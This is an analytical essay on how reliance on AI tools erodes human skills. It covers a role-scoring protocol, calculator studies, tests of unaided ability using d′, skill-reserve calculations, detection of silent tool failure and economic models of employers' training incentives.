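Appiah argues that some abilities have value that a calculation like this cannot measure. He thinks most deskilling is benign. Some crafts disappear along with their equipment, as telegraph operators' did, and sometimes people escape drudgery such as scrubbing laundry by hand. Even benign deskilling can do some harm. At a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett studied, workers at screens replaced men who had judged the bread by eye and nose. The new workers knew they weren't really bakers, and their labour was cheaper. But the old job had meant burned arms and strained backs, and a much wider range of people could do the new one.

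Appiah uses the term "erosive deskilling" for the gradual loss of basic mental or perceptual abilities with nothing gained in return. People seldom need these abilities but must have them when something goes wrong. Most of the questions above are meant to detect such losses.

His remaining category, constitutive deskilling, is the loss of capacities that make us human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy. People exercise these every day, and Appiah thinks losing them would change who we are. For example, a manager might have an AI system write all her letters of condolence to employees. The letters may be better than hers and may never cause offence, so she has no reason to stop if she considers only the results. But she no longer has to think about the person she is writing to.

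*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference paper, bases a similar distinction on autonomy. It would protect the capacities people need to make informed decisions about their own lives and to govern themselves democratically. It would also protect capacities that AI cannot simulate, and gives moral thinking as an example. This last category is less convincing, because people cannot really offload a capacity that no system can simulate, and if a system later can, the reason for protecting it disappears. Autonomy is a better reason, because it can matter that people make a decision themselves even when a system would have chosen well. The paper also argues that an electromagnetic pulse could knock out electronic equipment. That is a good reason to keep a skill in reserve, but it does not show that the skill is valuable in itself.

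Professionals may be tempted to put too much of their work in this protected category by calling it judgement. A doctor uses judgement to decide whether a spot on a screen is an adenoma, but her patient mainly wants her to be right. If a tool is right more often, the patient is better off when she relies on it. Her role is different when she helps someone choose between a risky operation and a shorter life without it, because the patient may need to reach that decision with another person. A useful test is whether anything would be lost if the tool were always right. If not, the skill should be weighed for offloading like any other.

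### Precedents, simulations and discharge letters

An organisation that asks these questions will often keep part of a step and offload the rest. Reasoning from them suggests where to divide legal research, engineering simulation and the writing of discharge letters, but only experiments could confirm that the divisions work.

An AI tool that searches for legal precedents can cite a decision that does not exist or does not support the point. The lawyer can catch this by looking up the decision herself, which takes minutes and does not depend on the tool. She can therefore let the tool run the searches, sort the results and format the citations. She has no equally simple way to notice a relevant decision that the tool missed, although an expert's search terms helped in the patent experiment.

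The lawyer therefore must still be able to frame the issue in several ways and know the field well enough to notice when a line of cases is missing. She can also follow the citations in a leading decision to look for cases the tool may have missed. Because she learns the field by reading decisions, she should keep reading the important ones in full, but she can leave to the tool the many irrelevant ones she once had to read.

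An engineer can offload much more of a simulation. The software solves the equations far more reliably than she could, and she learned how they work as a student. Mistakes are more likely in her inputs. If she models a bracket as rigidly fixed when its bolts allow it to move, the software will give a precise answer to the wrong problem. A second program given the same inputs will reproduce the error, so it is not an independent check. A physical test is an independent check, but for a bridge it comes too late.

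She therefore has to keep choosing the loads and boundary conditions herself, and she must be able to estimate the result, at least roughly. For example, a beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other bends eight times as far if its length doubles. An engineer who knows this will be suspicious if a part twice as long hardly bends more than the old one. Estimates like this take a few minutes, so keeping the skill takes little time.

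A hospital discharge letter tells the patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. A system can copy out the dates, test results and medicines, and a pharmacist can check the medicines against the hospital's records. Little is lost if doctors get slower at typing these up. But they need to stay good at deciding which findings mattered, why a medicine changed and who should follow up a pending test result. There is no record to check these decisions against, and a mistake may harm the patient weeks later, when nobody connects the harm with the letter. Junior doctors also learn to think about a case by making these decisions. A hospital could ask doctors to write the diagnosis, the changes and the plan in a few lines before they see a draft, then have the system build the letter around those lines.

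### A protocol for scoring roles

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a more formal protocol for financial services. They work at Santander's AI lab, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy. The protocol takes a role through five gates in order. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. The role then receives up to four risk scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more risk.

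The first two scores measure the loss of tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully write down) and the loss of resilience. If either reaches 0.70, the organisation keeps the human role. The other two measure regulatory exposure and damage to trust. If regulatory exposure reaches 0.70, AI does the work under human supervision. If damage to trust reaches 0.70, a person decides with AI assistance. If all four scores are below 0.70 but their weighted average is 0.60 or more, the role still gets human supervision.

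The formulas for the first two scores are:

Tacit-knowledge erosion = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Resilience reduction = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

Every term runs from 0 to 1. Codifiability measures how far rules and documents can capture the work. Irreversibility is high when the role requires long training and experience and only a few people have the knowledge. Criticality depends on how much damage an error does and how many other tasks rely on the role. In the second formula, recovery is high when there is no manual fallback and the organisation cannot tolerate much downtime. The adversarial term depends on whether the role detects new kinds of threat and how often cases go to a human for a decision. Correlation depends on how many automated systems rely on the role.

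Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give incident triage, the sorting and prioritising of failures in live computer systems, a score of only 0.08 for tacit knowledge but 0.82 for resilience, so the organisation keeps the role. There is no manual fallback and the tolerance for downtime is one hour, so the recovery term is close to 1 and adds about 0.34 to the resilience score. Five automated systems depend on the role, so the correlation term is at its maximum and adds 0.30. The adversarial term adds the remaining 0.18.

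The lab's own staff agreed on the weights by consensus in early 2026. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the weights a governance choice and expect other industries to change them. They tested the thresholds and found that each of the three example roles that fail a gate would still fail if the threshold were 14 per cent higher. They did not vary the weights inside each score, but these matter little for incident triage, where the adversarial term's weight would have to rise from 0.35 to about 0.6 to bring the score below 0.70.

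The weights matter more for tacit knowledge. Any role with a codifiability above 0.75 will pass the gate, however long the training takes and however serious the errors are. A fully codifiable role, for example, gets nothing from the first term, so it can score at most 0.60. The Finnish accountants' calculations were codifiable enough for software to take over, yet losing the skill caused serious trouble. The resilience gate might catch such a case, but the gate designed for lost knowledge could miss it.

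The inputs to the scores are a bigger problem. The adversarial term is lower for a role that already detects new threats, which seems backwards because an organisation has more to lose by removing people who detect them. Changing the answer about threat detection from no to yes lowers the resilience score by about 0.17, more than the 0.12 by which incident triage fails the gate. The tacit-knowledge score for incident triage also looks doubtful. The role could score as low as 0.08 only if someone rated its errors as low or medium impact, yet Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe it as the last line of defence when systems break. They acknowledge that they have not measured whether two analysts would rate the same role alike. They are also comparing the protocol with past automation decisions, but have no results yet.

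Steps that are each safe to automate can together leave a process that nobody is able to run by hand, which a step-by-step review can miss. The protocol therefore produces a warning when automated steps account for at least 80 per cent of the working time in a process, as they would if all five steps of a loan application were automated. But the warning disappears if regulations require a person to supervise even one step, such as deciding whether to lend. Required supervision is a weak safeguard, because a legal duty does not keep the supervisor competent. Until there is evidence for the scores, organisations would do better to use the protocol as a checklist than to base decisions on its totals.

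### What calculators did to arithmetic

Pocket calculators are the usual example of a tool that people feared would ruin a skill but didn't. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and one of 54 (Ellington, 2003), as evidence that calculators improved pupils' skills. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) summarises both reviews, and the figures it reports support a more modest conclusion.

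Tests that pupils took without calculators give the most direct evidence on unaided skill. The reviews report effects as fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. In these tests, Ellington found practically no effect on computation (−0.02), and Hembree and Dessart found a small gain (0.14). Calculators therefore did no general harm to unaided arithmetic. Pupils gained much more, 0.32 and 0.64 respectively, when they could also use calculators in the test.

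The one exception was fourth grade, when pupils are about nine or ten. In seven studies of that grade, those taught with calculators did worse by 0.15. An international comparison that Hodgen and colleagues cite found that pupils of about that age had lower attainment in countries with unrestricted calculator use than elsewhere, but four school years later the reverse was true. Differences between countries could have many other causes, but both results fit Osano's advice to build a skill before delegating it.

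Teaching also made a difference. In one English project, children used calculators throughout primary school, but teachers taught them mental methods and expected them to judge when to use the calculator. They became more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less.

These studies are a poor guide to deskilling among experts. They followed children who were still learning arithmetic, and most tested them right after the teaching. Hodgen and colleagues found too few delayed tests to say whether the skills lasted. The studies also can't show what happens to an adult who stops practising for ten years.

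Unlike a calculator, generative AI can attempt every part of a task. Osano points out that a calculator cannot formulate a problem or construct a proof, so pupils still had to learn to do these things. A calculator is also reliable at the few things it does, whereas a wrong answer from an AI system can be as fluent and confident as a right one, and a novice may not notice the difference.

Some evidence suggests that students are already learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a plot on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. In supervised placement tests,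 the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 44). In unsupervised tests, the relative odds rose by 85 per cent, which suggests that students were getting help from AI.

The researchers only inferred AI use from these patterns, and the interval for the supervised tests is wide. The comparison with calculators is also imperfect, because these students were probably using chatbots on their own, without lessons planned around them. But many professionals start using AI in much the same way.

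The calculator precedent is most useful for narrow, reliable tools that people adopt after learning the basics. An engineer who learned the equations by hand and now leaves them to simulation software is in much the same position as an older pupil with a calculator. A first-year doctor whose AI system drafts the whole discharge letter is in a different position, because the system selects which findings to include and she has not yet learned to do that herself.

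## Measuring unaided ability and the reserve an organisation needs

An organisation that decides to keep a skill needs to know how much of it the staff still have. The figures it already collects usually come from people working with the tool, and they can improve while the skill declines. Suppose a tool catches 90 of every 100 errors and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the rest, so together they catch 96. Some years later, an improved version of the tool catches 95, but the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of the rest. Together they now catch 96.5, so the organisation's figures have improved slightly even though the reviewer has become half as good at finding what the tool misses.

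### Scores with and without help

People can perform well with AI assistance without performing better on their own. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people finish a game of Othello, in which the player with more discs on the board wins. Players with a chat assistant that knew the best move ended with an average of 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those without one. Everyone then played two more games unaided, and the difference shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Among the 97 assisted players who finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). One player, whose only messages to the assistant were "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game and lost both unaided games.

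Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar problem with logic puzzles. They used 124 people's results from a phase in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI to predict how fast and accurately each person would work unaided in the next phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for people who had not. Both experiments show that a score earned with help is a poor guide to a score without it. But the participants in both were beginners who chose how much help to ask for, so these comparisons do not show that the help made anyone worse.

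Asking staff how well they would manage alone is no substitute for a test. In Li and colleagues' study, the assisted players rated their success in the unaided games higher than the other players did, though they had hardly done better. The pilot study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence in answers to the hardest maths problems exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. It had no comparison group and at most 36 people in each round, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

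### Designing the test

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe how an organisation could measure unaided ability directly. Their example is a team that uses an automated analysis service to review changes to important software.

The team begins by naming the error that reviewers must catch. "Good at reviewing code" is too vague to test, but "notices when a change lets one customer see another's data" is specific enough. The team also decides how quickly reviewers must find the error and what information they would still have if the service went down. The test cases should resemble those reviewers would face during a failure. If the service fails because the work has moved outside its reliable range, those cases will be unfamiliar, and a test on familiar ones will overstate the reviewers' ability.

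The cases must be new to the reviewers, and someone must have established the right answers independently. Where real errors are too rare, the team can plant some in work that others have already verified. Airports do this with software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

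Planted errors have to look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of these images, the screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They saw such problems in 65 per cent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 per cent of images of bags. Screeners could learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats, and their scores would then overstate their ability. Even realistic planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

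Next, the team tests the same people with and without the tool, on comparable cases. A low score without it may partly reflect people giving up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 people. Those who had used AI solved 76 per cent of the problems after losing access to it, while those who had never had it solved 89 per cent. The people who had used AI also skipped more problems. Recording skipped cases separately from wrong answers would help distinguish lost effort from lost skill. The team should also record how long people take, because reviewers who catch every error but work at a quarter of the usual speed could not cover the workload during an outage.

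The team then scores the tool alone on the same cases. British breast screening already has suitable test sets. Everyone who reads the X-rays must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which gives them 60 difficult cases twice a year, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023) in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) had a commercial AI system read 600 of these cases and compared its results with those of 1,258 human readers. The AI flagged 88.7 per cent of the breasts with cancer, practically the same as the average reader's 87.5 per cent.

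The difference was in the false alarms. The average reader flagged 20.8 per cent of the breasts without cancer, and the AI flagged 12.6 per cent. The AI's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it. Scoring only hits would have hidden this difference, and someone who flagged everything would have got a perfect score.

### Combining hits and false alarms in one score

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors and raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling good work from bad. Gan and Gan therefore use the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure from the study of perception that is meant to separate ability from suspicion:

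d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks, and the reviewer flags every case above some cut-off. The impressions from clean cases form one bell curve, and those from faulty cases form another, higher on the scale. The index d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. It equals z(share of faulty cases flagged) − z(share of clean cases flagged). The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 95 per cent becomes 1.645 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of case apart flags the same share of each and scores 0. The rates in Taib and colleagues' study give a d′ of about 1.96 for the average reader and 2.36 for the AI.

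Gan and Gan work through an example from a simulation in which organisations let practice decline as their tools improve. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real reviewers. One organisation's staff catch 50.0 per cent of errors without the tool and 91.1 per cent with it. In both conditions they wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean cases. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish errors from clean cases, is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 unaided and 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 with the tool. To catch 90 per cent of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, which is 2.926 before the terms are rounded.

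Under the model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up, so doubling d′ takes four times as much evidence. The staff's unaided d′ of 1.645 gives 2.71 when squared. People without the relevant training would already have 0.25 of this, which leaves 2.46 as trained capability. The target d′ of 2.926 gives 8.56 when squared, which requires a trained capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times what the staff have. They would not necessarily need 3.4 times as much practice, because that depends on how much each hour of practice adds.

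The index d′ separates ability from suspicion only if the two bell curves are equally wide, and in airport screening they do not seem to be. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 professional screeners inspect simulated bags, both as they normally would and when told to flag more of them. Their d′ fell when they flagged more, although they were no less skilled. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much easier to see than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one.

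Sterchi and colleagues also recommend reporting a related index, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for unequal widths. An organisation can also limit its comparisons to tests with similar false-alarm rates. Otherwise it might mistake a change in how readily people flag cases for a loss of skill.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures the d′ in Gan and Gan's example with a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, staff who catch 50 per cent of errors in the test might really catch anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent.

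This is precise enough to show that the staff are far below a 90 per cent target, but not that they are slowly getting worse. In the simulation, skill fades by 15 per cent per period without practice, which would lower the squared score by 0.37, less than half its standard error of about 0.8. To detect such a decline, an organisation needs more cases, longer intervals between tests or pooled results from many people.

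Extra clean cases improve the estimate most. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 100 clean cases produce only about five false alarms, so a difference of one or two changes the estimate considerably. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

By the same method, a single PERFORMS set, with about 32 breasts with cancer and 88 without, would measure one reader's d′ with a standard error of roughly 0.3. That is precise enough to identify a reader with serious problems, but not to track a gradual decline from one half-year to the next. Pooling a hospital's readers would estimate the trend better, but the average could hide one reader who can no longer do the work alone.

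### How much skill to hold in reserve

Staff who are skilled enough on the day the tool fails may not be a few months later. New training takes time, and their skill continues to fade in the meantime unless they keep in practice. An organisation therefore needs a skill reserve, meaning some unaided ability above the minimum, to last until the training is complete.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with an example in which the required capability is 1, staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each period, and new training first adds to it four periods after the outage begins. Staff must therefore rely on their existing skill for the current period and the next three. If they start with exactly 1, they fall below the requirement after one period. To still have 1 after three periods, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372.

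| Time since the tool failed | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

In general, the starting stock is the required capability divided by q<sup>L−1</sup>, where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts. The exponent is L − 1 because the old skill only has to last until the period before the new training takes effect.

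The same arithmetic applies to errors caught. Suppose the organisation in the earlier example must catch at least 50 per cent of errors throughout the wait. With a 10 per cent loss per period, staff who start at 50 per cent will catch about 41 per cent three periods later. To finish at 50 per cent, they have to start at about 60 per cent.

An organisation can estimate q by retesting people after an interval in which they hardly practised. If their squared score, less the untrained part, falls from 4.0 to 2.9 over three periods, about 90 per cent survives each period. If people did practise, the organisation needs records of how much, to separate what they lost from what they regained. It can estimate L from how long earlier trainees took to become competent, though this estimate is likely to be slightly too high because trainees may be useful before they are fully competent.

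No field study has yet provided these numbers for a real checking task. The 10 per cent loss and the four periods are hypothetical, and the constant rate of loss is an assumption. The pilots' results suggest that memory for procedures may fade faster than hand control, so an organisation should estimate each skill separately. Staff who leave take their skill with them, which also lowers q.

The reserve may be larger than necessary because the model assumes that the outage lasts until the new training takes effect, and that staff regain no skill from working by hand in the meantime. It could also be too small, because the model assumes that the organisation notices at once when the tool fails, and that nobody deliberately introduces errors of a kind the staff are bad at catching.

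This calculation starts from the share of errors that staff must catch, whereas practice rules in aviation and nuclear power mostly require a set number of shifts or landings. Unlike the break-even calculation for practice, it does not need an estimate of how often the tool will fail, which an organisation can seldom get from its own history. However, the organisation may pay for a reserve it never uses.

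### Ways to need a smaller reserve

An organisation needs no reserve for decisions that can wait until the tool returns. The software team, for example, may be able to stop releasing changes until the analysis service is back. An emergency department cannot stop treating patients, but it may be able to bring in outside specialists. If they could start one period after the tool failed, the department's own staff would have to cover only the current period, and a capability of 1 would be enough.

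The organisation could also accept more false alarms during an outage. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who flag 20 per cent of clean cases instead of 5 per cent catch 78.9 per cent of errors instead of 50.0 per cent. The capability they need for a 90 per cent target falls from 8.31 to 4.26. But someone has to examine four times as many false alarms without the tool.

The gain may also be smaller in practice, because these figures assume equally wide bell curves. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated that impressions of harmless bags were about half as spread out as impressions of bags with prohibited items. If the same were true of the software reviewers, those who caught 50.0 per cent at the lower false-alarm rate would catch only about 66 per cent at the higher one.

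A second check lowers the capability that staff need by the square of its own d′, but only if it is independent of both the main tool and the staff. For example, a backup tool with a d′ of 2 would catch about 64 per cent of errors on its own, with 5 per cent false alarms, and would lower the capability that staff need for the 90 per cent target from 8.31 to 4.31.

Training already under way also helps, but its timing matters. In the example with a requirement of 1, suppose a course will add 0.3 to the staff's capability one period after the tool fails. The starting stock they need then falls from 1.372 to about 1.04. If the course instead ends two periods after the failure, the starting stock they need falls only to about 1.23, because their capability would otherwise drop below 1 before the course raised it.

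### When the tool fails without anyone noticing

A reserve is of little use if nobody notices when it is needed. Gan and Gan point out that code can compile even when a security scanner has failed to analyse it, so a team might keep releasing software that the scanner hasn't checked. A tool can also keep producing reports while becoming less accurate, perhaps because the work has gradually moved beyond the cases it handles reliably.

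Periodically testing the tool alone on new cases from current work can reveal this. In Gan and Gan's example, the tool has a d′ of 2.5. If a later test gave 1.5, the tool would have lost almost two-thirds of the information it used to supply, since the square of d′ falls from 6.25 to 2.25. Testing it on old cases could miss the problem, because the tool may still do well on the kind of work it was built for.

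The same tests can show whether staff are using a working tool properly. If staff and tool contribute independent evidence, the squares of their separate scores should add up to the square of their combined score, as they do in the example: 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96, the square of 2.993. If the staff scored only 2.5 with the tool, they would catch about 80 per cent of errors instead of 91, no more than the tool catches alone.

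One possible explanation is automation bias. But staff and the tool might also detect the same things, or the tool might report only a pass or fail, without a confidence level. Cases where the tool was wrong help distinguish these explanations. If people usually catch such errors when working alone but miss them when the tool has passed the case, they are probably deferring to it.

A tool can work badly even when its d′ is stable. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. It distinguished cancers from healthy cases as well as it had on older data. But after about two weeks it was flagging 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, more than twice as many as the first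 human reader. The researchers had set its cut-off with data from 2016, and by 2023 the cases had changed. After they reset the cut-off, the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

The false alarms were easy to notice because they were common. Missed cancers would have been much harder to detect from routine results, since screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women. Test sets with many known cancers help, but an organisation has to keep adding recent cases or it will miss changes like the one in London.

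Tools that report a probability instead of a yes or no can also fail because the probability becomes inaccurate. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation after their introduction. The systems' risk estimates often became unreliable before their ranking of patients by risk got noticeably worse. If every estimate doubled, for example, d′ could stay the same while doctors treated patients who did not need treatment. Missing or late input data gave an earlier warning than patients' outcomes, which took time to reach the records. The study covered only four systems, so the order of events may differ elsewhere, but an organisation can monitor missing data easily and without knowing the right answers.

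Silent failure is hardest to detect where nobody looks at the cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if the AI clears normal X-rays alone, hospitals can no longer compare its reports with radiologists'. It suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the cleared X-rays. The sample would have to be large, because if one in 200 cleared X-rays were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain no errors about 37 per cent of the time. Radiologists would also get less practice at finding subtle abnormalities in X-rays that look normal, so the hospital would need to test whether they still could.

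## Why employers may keep too little skill

An organisation can know how much unaided skill its staff have left and still decide not to develop more. Involving people in work that a tool does better lowers output now. The benefit comes later, when the tool fails, and part of it may go to the workers, their next employer or the public. Several economic models of this choice from 2026 show how sensible decisions can leave an organisation with little skill, but most of their numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

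### Output now, ability later

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Google, where AI generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it. Working through each change in detail takes an engineer longer than skimming it, but leaves her better prepared to write the code herself when the assistant is unavailable or cannot do the task well.

Their model has two periods and, in its first version, a single firm that decides how much to involve each worker. A worker's skill, s, is the share of a standard workload that she completes correctly on her own. The AI's capability, α, is the share it completes when it does not fail, and π is the probability that it fails. The worker's involvement, h, ranges from 0, when the AI does the work alone, to 1. The analysis covers workers whom the AI outperforms (s < α).

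When the AI fails, she does the work alone and produces s. When it works, her involvement pulls the result down towards her own level:

Expected output = (1 − π) × [α − δh(α − s)] + π × s

Here δ measures how strongly her involvement affects the result. Because s is below α, any involvement lowers output today. But it also changes her skill in the next period:

Next period's skill = s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

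The speed of learning is φ and the speed of forgetting is γ. With no involvement, the square bracket equals −γ and her skill falls. Her skill stays constant when the bracket is zero, which requires involvement of h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ). If φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, she needs 57 per cent involvement when the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent when it fails 5 per cent of the time. She needs more involvement with the more reliable system because it gives her less practice, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

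### A small numerical case

In one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 between the two periods, and its probability of failure falls from 45 to 35 per cent. Each unit of output earns the firm 3.65, and δ is 0.05. A worker with skill s earns s<sup>1.2</sup>, so wages rise faster at higher levels of skill. The firm values income in the second period at 95 per cent of income in the first.

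The table applies these values to two workers and compares full involvement in the first period with no involvement. Neither worker is involved in the second period, because the firm has no later period to prepare for.

| | Worker with skill 0.2 | Worker with skill 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Later skill if left out | 0.151 | 0.384 |
| Later skill if fully involved | 0.237 | 0.412 |
| Revenue lost now | 0.030 | 0.010 |
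| Extra revenue later, when the AI fails | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Extra wages later | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| Net gain later, valued today | 0.034 | 0.008 |

The firm benefits from involving the weaker worker, because it gives up 0.030 now for a gain worth 0.034, but it does not benefit from involving the stronger one. On these figures, the firm fully involves workers with skill below about 0.22, partly involves those between 0.22 and 0.29, and leaves out those above 0.29.

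The firm chooses the weaker worker because her wage rises less as she gains skill. Each unit of skill raises her wage by 0.86, compared with 1.00 for the stronger worker, so the firm keeps more of the extra revenue. She also gains three times as much skill because she is three times as far behind the AI, but this does not explain the choice, since involving her also reduces output by three times as much. The firm wants the cheapest fallback and has no reason to train anyone beyond that.

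The decision depends heavily on how likely the AI is to fail later. If that probability were 30 per cent instead of 35, the gain from involving the weaker worker would fall to 0.019, and the firm would leave her out too. The AI's later capability makes no difference, because her skill matters only when the AI is not working.

Two assumptions in the model limit how far an employer can rely on its results. The first is that a failure leads only to lost output, not to injuries or lawsuits from clients. The second is that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that recent practice predicts airline pilots' precision better than long experience does.

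### When staff can leave

The second version of the model has two identical firms, and workers can move between them. Both firms pay the market wage for a given level of skill, as employers with fixed salary bands tend to do, so neither can attract workers with higher pay. They can instead offer jobs that build more skill, which will raise a worker's wage later.

This can reverse the earlier pattern, so that firms involve the most skilled of the workers whom the AI outperforms. Involving such a worker reduces output only slightly, because her work is nearly as good as the AI's. A given gain in skill also adds more to her future wage, so she has more reason to choose the firm that offers it. Because their wages rise steeply with skill, skilled workers were expensive to train when nobody could leave, but now training is a good way to recruit them.

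Singh and colleagues prove the full reversal only for the last period and only for workers not too far below the AI. The AI must also fail often enough for a skilled worker's extra output to cover her higher wage. A hospital might keep its best doctors in practice because they get the difficult patients, but firms in the model have no such reason because every case is equally hard.

Mobility also changes how firms respond to better AI. A more capable system leads them to involve workers more, because workers have more to learn from it. A more reliable system can increase or decrease involvement, and in one illustration involvement is highest when the AI fails about half the time. This result assumes that workers learn both from watching the AI work and from taking over when it fails, and Singh and colleagues found that it weakens or disappears if workers learn from only one.

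### Who pays for portable skill

Economists have long doubted that employers will pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, gives the example of a doctor who trains at one hospital and whose skills are useful at others. In a competitive labour market, other hospitals would offer her a wage that reflects her new skills, and the first hospital would have to match it. Her wage would rise by as much as her output, leaving the hospital with no return on the training. The hospital would therefore train her only if she paid for it by accepting a lower wage during training.

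Practising without AI is training of this kind whenever other employers value the skill. *Beyond Becker* explains that, on Becker's argument, workers who can pay for such training, out of savings or through lower wages, will buy the right amount, so a shortage should arise only if they cannot borrow. But it is hard to imagine a radiologist on a fixed pay scale negotiating a pay cut in return for reading some scans without software. Even if she could, she would be buying the skill for its effect on her wages, which may not reflect its value to her patients.

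Employers can have a reason to invest in workers' skill if wages rise more slowly with skill than output does. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, argue that frictions in the labour market can compress wages in this way. The single firm in Singh and colleagues' model benefits from such a gap. In their numerical case, about two-thirds of the extra revenue from the weaker worker's skill went to higher wages, and the firm kept the rest.

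Once workers can move, the outcome depends on how much they care about the skill a job builds. Singh and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if workers care little, firms involve them no more than the single firm would and usually less, as Becker's argument suggests. If workers care a great deal, a firm may invest more in skill to attract them. They also give an example in which one of two identical firms builds skill and the other builds none. The second firm benefits when trained workers move, and earns about 3.6 per cent more per worker than the first.

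Becker's direction seems more likely in practice. Applicants can compare salaries before they accept a job, but they can rarely tell how much unaided work the job will involve.

### The augmentation trap

An employer may also undervalue skill by looking less far ahead than the worker does. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models one worker and a decision-maker, who may be the worker herself or her manager. The decision-maker chooses what share of the worker's work to do with AI, knowing exactly how this will affect her skill. In the model, a worker who does half her work with AI gradually falls to half her potential.

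In the simplest case, the tool helps novices and experts equally, and the model comes down to two relationships. If u is the share of work done with AI and a is the benefit of the tool, then

Output = skill + au − u²

and skill drifts towards 1 − u, where 1 is her full potential. The u² term allows for the fact that people delegate the easiest tasks first. The best share of AI use is [a − k ÷ (k + d)] ÷ 2, where k is the speed at which skill changes and d is the decision-maker's discount rate. Someone with a high discount rate gives little weight to later years and therefore uses more AI.

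Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 and k is 0.3 a year. The worker expects a long career and discounts future output at 10 per cent a year. Her manager, whose bonus depends on the next few quarters, discounts it at 50 per cent.

| | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 31.3% |
| Output at first (1 without AI) | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.90 |
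| Total output at the worker's discount rate (100 without AI) | 101.6 | 98.0 |

When the worker decides, she ends up slightly less productive than before she had the tool, but she accepts this because she values the early gains more than the later loss. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss, and the only person it harms is the worker who chose it. When the manager decides, the early gains are larger, but to the worker they are not worth the later loss. She would have been better off if the firm had never adopted AI, and Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. The trap can also arise when manager and worker look equally far ahead, if her skill has value to her that the manager ignores, such as helping her get a better job elsewhere.

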